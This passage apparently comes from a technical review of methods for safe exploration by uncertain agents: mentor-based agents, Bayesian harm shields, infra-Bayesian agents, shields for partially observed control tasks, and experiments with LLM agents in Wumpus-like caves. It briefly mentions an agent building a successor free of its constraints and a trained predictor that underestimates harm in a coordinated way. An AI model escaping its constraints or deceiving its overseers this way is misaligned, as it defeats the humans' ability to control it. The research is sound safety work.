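Unlike the 2020 paper, this one also limits how far the agent can fall short of its best mentor. The total shortfall over $T$ steps grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shrinks to zero. But the bound includes a term of $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$. The shortfall in any step is at most 1, so the total can never exceed $T$, and with $L = 1000$ the bound doesn't improve on that until about $2 \times 10^{20}$ steps have passed. The agent might do much better than the bound, but nobody has run it, because no program can compute it exactly.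 Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### The most alarming plausible model

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) do without the mentor. They propose, in effect, a shield that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. Since the true world model is unknown, they look for an estimate that is at least as high as the true probability.

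They illustrate this with a committee whose members have different theories, one of them correct. If the members vote, the correct one may be outvoted. If the committee instead acts on the highest harm probability that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true probability. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, the shield should use only those with enough support from the evidence. In the cave, averaging over both kinds gives [1,2] a hazard probability of 0.006, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 allows the step. The same shield blocks the step if it uses the still cave's figure of 0.2.

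The simpler of their two bounds assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. The shield multiplies each model's probability by the harm probability it predicts, and uses the model with the highest product. After enough observations, the true harm probability is no higher than the one this model predicts. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough. An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they aren't independent.

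The second bound drops that assumption. The shield ranks the models by probability and keeps a model if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every step and for every action:

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{models kept}} P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm})$$

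Both bounds require a countable collection of models in which the true one has a prior above zero. If still caves have a prior of 0.02 and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.001. After a quiet start, still caves have a probability of 0.031, so the shield keeps them and blocks the step. If the designer leaves out still caves, their prior is zero and no α is small enough.

In an ordinary cave, the agent could rule out the still kind by feeling a single breeze. But the shield blocks both [1,2] and [2,1], so the agent never feels one.

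Bengio and colleagues also consider independent data when the true model is missing from the collection. The probability then concentrates on the models whose predictions of the observations are closest to the truth, and these may not be the safest. For example, if an agent visits many still caves and can vary $p$ but not the breeze rule, its best fit is a world with almost no pits.

They tested the shields on an "exploding bandit", a machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and the agent must infer which of them affect the arm's average reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the run ends, so the most rewarding arms tend to be the most dangerous. A run lasts at most 25 steps.

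Over 10,000 runs, the behavior of the second bound's shield depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like a shield that averages over the models, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With large α, it usually underestimated the risk of the arms whose true harm probability was 0.5.

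The bound applies only at cautious settings of α. The 1024 possible sets of relevant features are all equally likely at first, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. The true set was always among the 1024, so the experiment can't show how the shields handle a missing hazard. It does show how much reward the agent gives up for the guarantee even when the true set is included.

Later work has mostly concerned whether an AI system can be trusted to supply such estimates. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that is trained to match the probabilities Bayes' rule gives for a fixed set of data and is not rewarded for the effects of its predictions. Training might still produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. They bound the probability of this by the product of two numbers: the largest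 share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, and how much training could increase that share. They argue that both are small.

This protects against a dishonest predictor but not an ignorant one. The paper measures safety by the Bayesian probabilities rather than the truth, and its theorems do not establish whether the data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. If a predictor's prior excludes still caves, it will honestly report that [1,2] is safe.

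### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

The methods so far require the collection to include a complete model of the true world. This is hard to satisfy because the world contains the agent and is more complicated than any agent in it. Diffractor (the pen name of Alex Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) set out a theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the truth only has to lie inside the set. A hypothesis can therefore specify some features of the world and leave the rest open.

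In the cave, a hypothesis might be that each pit has a probability of at most 0.1 of giving off no breeze. This probability may vary from pit to pit, and the agent needs no model of what makes a pit silent. If $p = 0.2$ and the agent feels no breeze at the start, the probability of a pit in [1,2] is at most 0.02 / 0.82 ≈ 0.024. With the usual score of −1000 for death, the step is worthwhile even in the worst case if the agent gains more than 25 points by surviving it. But if half of all pits are silent, the hypothesis is false and the calculation guarantees nothing.

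For a single step, this is the same calculation as in an interval model. The difference lies in how the agent updates. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain, the agent stores each distribution $\mu$ with a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and values a policy by

$$\min_{(\lambda,\,\mu,\,b)} \big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{reward}] + b\big)$$

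The agent chooses the policy that makes this highest. When an observation rules out some possible outcomes, the agent adds the reward it would have expected from them to $b$ instead of discarding it.

Suppose an agent has two candidate distributions. Under both, it will hear water with probability 0.5, and if it does, it must go left or right.

| | No water | Water, goes left | Water, goes right |
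|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Second distribution | 0 | 10 | 4 |

If the agent plans in advance to go left, it averages 5 under either distribution. If it plans to go right, it averages 7 under the first and 2 under the second. Left has the better worst case, so it plans to go left. Then it hears water. If it now forgets the "no water" column, left guarantees 0 and right guarantees 4, so it switches to right. With the infra-Bayesian update, it adds 5 to the first distribution's score and 0 to the second's. The worst cases are again 5 for left and 2 for right, so it keeps to its plan.

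Keeping to a plan isn't always the safer choice. This agent goes left, where it may get nothing, because of a reward it would have received in a situation that didn't arise. The rover that drove into a tunnel that was probably rocky was also following a plan that had looked acceptable on average before the sensor reading.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems in which every choice is a separate round. In one test, two arms give a point with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, choosing the better arm also sometimes loses 1000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents need a prior for it. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the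 expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds it lost 39.6 points, the same loss as choosing the poorer arm 99 times. All the agents had risky worlds among their hypotheses, so the test shows the effect of giving those worlds the wrong weight, not of leaving them out.

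### What the agent must still include, and what it costs

None of these guarantees covers a hazard that the agent's hypotheses exclude, but they differ in what those hypotheses must include. Cohen and Hutter's theorem and both of the 2024 bounds require the true model to be among them. An infra-Bayesian agent needs a set that contains the true model. The safety result for the golden handcuffs requires the least, because its proof uses only the fact that the prior contains, for every simple event, a world in which disaster follows that event. Including the true model matters for how well that agent performs.

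Including more hypotheses makes more of the harmless actions look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. Some simple models fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action, and nobody has shown how to limit how much the agent loses by acting on those predictions. More computing power wouldn't solve this. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. In a cave where the air may be still even near a pit, an agent without a torch or a mentor can find out whether a new square has a pit only by stepping into it, so it must either accept some risk or leave without the gold.

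## Experiments comparing sets, probabilities and intervals

A shield that uses only the set of possible states needs no probabilities, but it may block so many actions that the agent can do nothing useful. Scarbro and Mangal measured this trade-off by running the same controller with five shields and counting how often the agent came to harm and how often it had no allowed action left.

### Five shields, four tasks

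The shields differ in how they keep track of where the agent may be:

- The **support-based** shield of Carr and colleagues tracks which states are possible and ignores how probable they are.
- The **observation** shield estimates the state from the latest sensor reading and ignores earlier ones.
- The **single-belief** shield updates one ordinary belief throughout the run and treats the sensor's estimated error rates as exact.
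- The **interval** shield keeps a belief envelope instead of a single belief.
- The **sampling** shield keeps 500 beliefs that fit the same intervals. It is cheaper than the interval shield, but it can miss the worst case.

All the shields except the support-based one use the threshold β on the probability that an action is acceptable. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values of β from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Task | What the agent must do | States | Possible readings | Steps |
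|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | keep an aircraft close to the runway's centre line | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | avoid the obstacles on a 7 by 7 grid | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| Cart-pole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | avoid crashing or running out of fuel on a 7 by 7 grid | 344 | 29 | 30 |

For each task, one neural network trained by reinforcement learning chose actions based on the last ten readings and actions. When a shield blocked the network's choice, the agent took a random allowed action instead. A run counted as stuck if the shield allowed no action, as failed if the agent broke the safety rule, and as safe otherwise. Each condition had 200 runs, and in each run the simulation drew the sensor's true error rates at random from within the intervals.

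### The fewest failures

This table shows each shield at the threshold where it had the fewest failures. Each cell gives the share of runs that failed and the share that got stuck.

| Shield | Taxiing | Obstacle | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based | 9% / 91% | 1% / 99% | too costly to compute |
| Observation | 8.5% / 91.5% | 1% / 99% | 0% / 97.5% |
| Single-belief | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52.5% | 0% / 84% |
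| Sampling | 26.5% / 26.5% | 8.5% / 86% | 0% / 100% |
| Interval | 25.5% / 21.5% | 5.5% / 80.5% | too costly to compute |

On cart-pole, the interval shield again required too much computation. The choice among the other four shields made almost no difference. They failed in 0.5% to 1.5% of runs and never got stuck.

In the taxiing task, no support was winning, so the support-based shield had no action to allow, yet 9% of runs still failed. My guess is that some runs start in the failure state, which is one of the 16 states in the taxiing task and one of the 50 in Obstacle. If the simulation picks the starting state at random, about 6% of taxiing runs and 2% of Obstacle runs would fail before any shield could act, which fits the figures.

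In Obstacle, the interval shield failed about a third as often as the single-belief shield, mainly because it stopped more runs. It had 2.5 safe runs for every failure, compared with 2.0 for the single-belief shield.

The interval shield's advantage in the taxiing task is less certain. Scarbro and Mangal chose each shield's threshold using the same runs that they report, which makes every shield's results look better than they should. At a threshold of 0.95 for both, the interval shield failed in 34% of runs and the single-belief shield in 35.5%. At 0.9, the rates were 25.5% and 36%. In another series of taxiing runs, they varied the width of the intervals. Under the least favourable error rates they could find, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield, but the interval shield completed only 53.5% of its runs safely, compared with 70%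 for the single-belief shield.

In the main experiment, unfavourable error rates made the interval shield stricter but had less effect on its failure rate. In the taxiing task, its lowest failure rate rose from 25.5% to 27%, while the share of stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%.

### The most safe runs

A designer may care more about finishing the task. The next table shows each shield at the threshold that gave the most safe runs. It lists the share of runs that failed, then the share that were safe.

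| Shield | Taxiing | Obstacle | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based | 9% / 0% | 1% / 0% | too costly to compute |
| Observation | 64% / 36% | 12.5% / 9.5% | 3% / 97% |
| Single-belief | 36% / 63% | 30% / 42% | 0.5% / 62% |
| Sampling | 39% / 60% | 21.5% / 32.5% | 0.5% / 18.5% |
| Interval | 25.5% / 53% | 20.5% / 31% | too costly to compute |

The single-belief shield now does best in the taxiing task and in Obstacle. Whether its extra safe runs justify its extra failures depends on the value of a safe run. If a failure scores −1000, a stuck run 0 and a safe run $V$, the interval shield averages $0.53V - 255$ in the taxiing task and the single-belief shield averages $0.63V - 360$. The single-belief shield is better when $V$ is above 1050, and the interval shield is better when $V$ is between about 480 and 1050. Below about 480, the aircraft does better by staying where it is, which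 scores 0.

The interval shield also takes much longer to check an action, averaging 83 milliseconds per check in the taxiing task, compared with 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. Some of its strictness comes from approximation. Its lowest estimate of the probability that an action was acceptable was, on average, about 0.05 below the lowest estimate Scarbro and Mangal found by sampling beliefs. With a threshold of 0.95, a gap of that size is enough to block an action that is acceptable with probability 0.97.

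### How much a reading reveals

Scarbro and Mangal attribute most of these differences to how much each reading reveals about the state. In cart-pole, a reading almost identifies the state, so the set of possible states is small and the belief is concentrated on one of them. Every shield therefore makes nearly the same decisions.

In Obstacle, each of the three readings fits many states, and an action that is safe in one state may be fatal in another, so a single reading gives the observation shield little information. The support-based shield uses the history, but it treats a state with probability 0.0001 like one with probability 0.49, and each action is nearly always unsafe in some possible state. The other shields use beliefs, which distinguish likely states from unlikely ones, so they still allow some runs to finish.

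The taxiing task shows that the number of possible readings is a poor guide to whether probabilities matter. The task has as many readings as states, but the camera errs so often that several positions usually remain plausible, so both the probabilities and the uncertainty about them matter.

The Refuel results are harder to interpret. The agent's readings don't show whether it has crashed or run out of fuel, so a shield can infer danger only from the history. Yet with the observation shield, which ignores the history, the agent completed 97% of runs. The controller remembers ten steps, and at a threshold of 0.5 the shield may seldom have interfered. The comparison doesn't include the controller without a shield, so we can't tell how much the shield contributed.

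### Conformal sets

Scarbro and Mangal also tested a shield that uses conformal prediction sets. It blocks any action that would be unsafe in at least one position in the current set, and it ignores earlier images. This test used simulated taxiing images from an earlier study, so its figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Shield and setting | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
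| Conformal, 95% sets | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval, β = 0.9 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single-belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield therefore either stopped most runs or let most of them fail. One reason is that its guarantee covers only a single image. If the errors are independent, sets that are right for 95% of images are right for all 20 images of a run only 36% of the time. Sets that are right for 99.5% of images are more often right for a whole run, but they contain so many positions that few actions are safe in all of them.

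### Limits of the comparison

These problems are small, with at most 344 states, and the interval shield could handle only the two smallest. Scarbro and Mangal used real camera errors for the main taxiing test and trained their own perception model for cart-pole, but in the two grid tasks they wrote the sensor model by hand and added noise to it. They also changed Refuel so the agent could observe less, because a trained controller could solve the original almost perfectly, which left little for a shield to improve.

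The sensor's true error rates always lay within the intervals. The experiments therefore can't show how the interval shield performs when its intervals are wrong, or when its model leaves out a hazard.

At a threshold of 0.95, 94% of Obstacle runs and 66% of taxiing runs avoided failure, while the proven bounds are only 28% and 36%.

### Better estimates in the Wumpus world

An older experiment used a single belief throughout and varied only how the agent calculated it. In *A New Approach to Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Decision Making* (2023), Henderson, Nishida and colleagues tested three agents in the full Wumpus world, with the monster and a pit probability of 0.2. Each agent moved to the nearest of the squares with the lowest estimated danger. One estimated the danger with a handwritten formula, and another by sampling random boards that fitted its observations.

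The third agent turned the rules of the game into equations that link the probabilities of their parts, and solved them together. It assumed that the parts were independent, which picks out one answer where the rules may allow many. For example, suppose statement X has a probability of 0.7, and "X is false or Y is true" also has a probability of 0.7. The probability of Y could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, but the solver gives 0.57.

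Henderson and colleagues tested the agents on ten sets of 1000 boards. Every board had a path to the gold that avoided the pits. On average, the agent with the handwritten formula succeeded on 605 boards in 1000, the one with the equations on 617, and the one that sampled boards on 625. The sampled estimates were the closest to the true probabilities, but the agent using them succeeded on only 20 more boards in 1000 than the agent with the formula. The agents chose squares by comparing risks, so an error in an estimate mattered only when it changed which square looked safest.

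Even the best agent failed on more than a third of the boards. The agents kept exploring until they died or found the gold, and Henderson and colleagues didn't test an agent that went home when no square was provably safe. Their results therefore show the value of a better estimate but not the value of using probabilities at all.

### Language models in the cave

A language model usually has no explicit set of worlds or belief, only the text of the game so far. *LLM-Cave* tested five models on boards of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 squares, with 150 games each. GPT-4o mini found the gold in 44% of games, o1-mini in 65%, DeepSeek R1 in 74%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 77% and Claude 3.5 in 78%. These models are now old, and the differences between the best three could be due to chance.

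In one version, o1-mini had to state at each step where it thought the pits and the monster were, and it received this guess back with the next observation. Its success rate rose from 65% to 79%, but it had to process about 70% more text. The guess lists squares without probabilities. It is more like the most plausible world in a ranking than a set of worlds, because it needn't include every possibility.

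For the weaker GPT-4o mini, the researchers instead added a second copy of the model that scored each proposed move for safety and could replace the move. Success rose from 44% to 51%, but with 150 games this gain could easily be due to chance.

These success rates don't measure caution, because an agent that leaves without the gold counts as unsuccessful, just like one that dies. The game also penalizes death lightly, deducting 20 points for falling into a pit and awarding 50 for finding the gold. If surviving the next step guaranteed finding the gold, an agent should accept a risk of death of up to 50/70, or 71%, compared with 50% under the textbook's scores.

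### Paying to look

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a game in which a model has to collect three keys and open a door. The model sees only the 5 by 5 squares around it, and sees some of them incorrectly. It can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares. Hazards reduce its score and spread to neighbouring squares. The border of each grid is wall, so the smallest grid has 16 usable squares, as many as the cave. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model won.

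| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 games, each rate has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so much of the change in ranking from one grid size to the next may be chance. Stronger models have also appeared since.

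The models differed more clearly in how they used their sensors. GPT-5 mini looked around much more than the others at the start of a game, and when it won, it needed the fewest steps on every grid. It also had the best score on the smallest and largest grids. But Pezeshkpour and Hruschka averaged steps and scores over won games only, which leaves out the penalties from lost games, and GPT-5 mini lost most of its games. Qwen3 hardly looked around at all. It spent its early energy trying out squares with unknown effects, and won one game in 150.

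### Facts that a model assumes

A planner can also fill gaps in its knowledge with guesses. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared this with planning only on observed facts. In one task, a model had to reach a coin in a named room without knowing how nine rooms were connected. In the other, it had to move an object between rooms in a house whose layout and contents it couldn't see.

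The cautious agents planned only as far as their observations allowed, usually to the next unexplored room. The bold agents assumed every missing fact, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when a move failed. In the coin task, the researchers could also give the bold agents accurate statistics, for example that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases.

The cautious and bold agents solved about the same number of problems, but the cautious ones usually made far fewer failed attempts. The bold agents called the language model about 40% less often than the cautious ones when they were given the statistics, and only slightly less often when they weren't. The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the comparison can't show how they would have used them.

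Huang and colleagues also found that the models treated the statistics almost as facts. If a plan depends on five independent facts that each hold 83% of the time, it works only 39% of the time. In these tasks, the simulator rejects an impossible move and the agent tries again, but an agent that wrongly assumed [1,3] was clear would get no second attempt. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the cautious strategy where the stakes are high and the surroundings unfamiliar.

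### Known true, known false and unknown

Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, built a robot planner that records whether each fact, such as "this cup is empty", is known to be true, known to be false or unknown. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, supplies these values. The planner can then include actions that only provide information. For example, the robot can look into a cup from above before picking it up, since picking up a full cup counts as a failure.

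The planner assumes that each observation will give the result its plan needs, and replans if it doesn't. This works because observing does no harm.

Zhao and colleagues compared their planner with three methods that used the same model, GPT-4o, but kept no explicit record of what was unknown. The table gives the share of ten simulated runs that succeeded.

| Method | Cups in plain view | Objects hidden in a drawer | Sealed boxes to weigh |
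|---|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from images | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Describes the images, then plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Labels facts true or false, then plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Labels facts true, false or unknown, then plans | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The gap on the two tasks with hidden facts is too large to be chance, even with only ten runs. But the results don't show how much of the gap is due to the value "unknown", because the successful method also used a conventional planning program, while the other three used a language model to plan.

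The record has two weaknesses for dangerous tasks. First, it can't represent doubt about an answer, since the planner treats every answer from the vision model as correct. If the model mistakes a full cup for an empty one, the robot picks it up. Second, the record stores each fact separately. In the stuck position it would mark [1,3], [2,2] and [3,1] as unknown, which allows all eight arrangements of pits when only five are possible. An agent with only this record would need another way to deduce, after surviving [1,3], that [2,2] has a pit.

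Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, use a vision model's uncertainty in planning. For each fact, they take the probability the model assigns to "true" or "false", or use 0.5 if its most likely answer is that it can't tell. From these they calculate the probability of each complete state, treating the facts as independent except where the rules of the task link them. They then collect states, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold, and look for one plan that works from every state collected. In simulated household tasks, this method succeeded more often than methods that treated the model's answers as certain. One of those methods kept sending the robot to a bowl it couldn't see inside a cabinet.

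The result depends on how well the probabilities reflect the vision model's error rate. When the robot takes another image, the method multiplies the odds from the old and new answers, which assumes that their errors are independent. In one example, the vision model mistakes a radio behind the robot's gripper for a book in its grip. If the model gave this wrong answer a probability of 0.8 in each of three similar images, the robot's belief in it would rise to 0.985.

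Choosing the most probable states can also make the decision depend on how a tie is broken. In the stuck position with $p = 0.2$ and a threshold of 0.65, the agent explores or goes home depending on which of the equally probable worlds B, C and D joins world A, as with conformal sets. Azran and colleagues mention an earlier method that instead chooses the set of states with the lowest-cost plan. If the agent preferred getting the gold to leaving, that method would pick B or C and never D.
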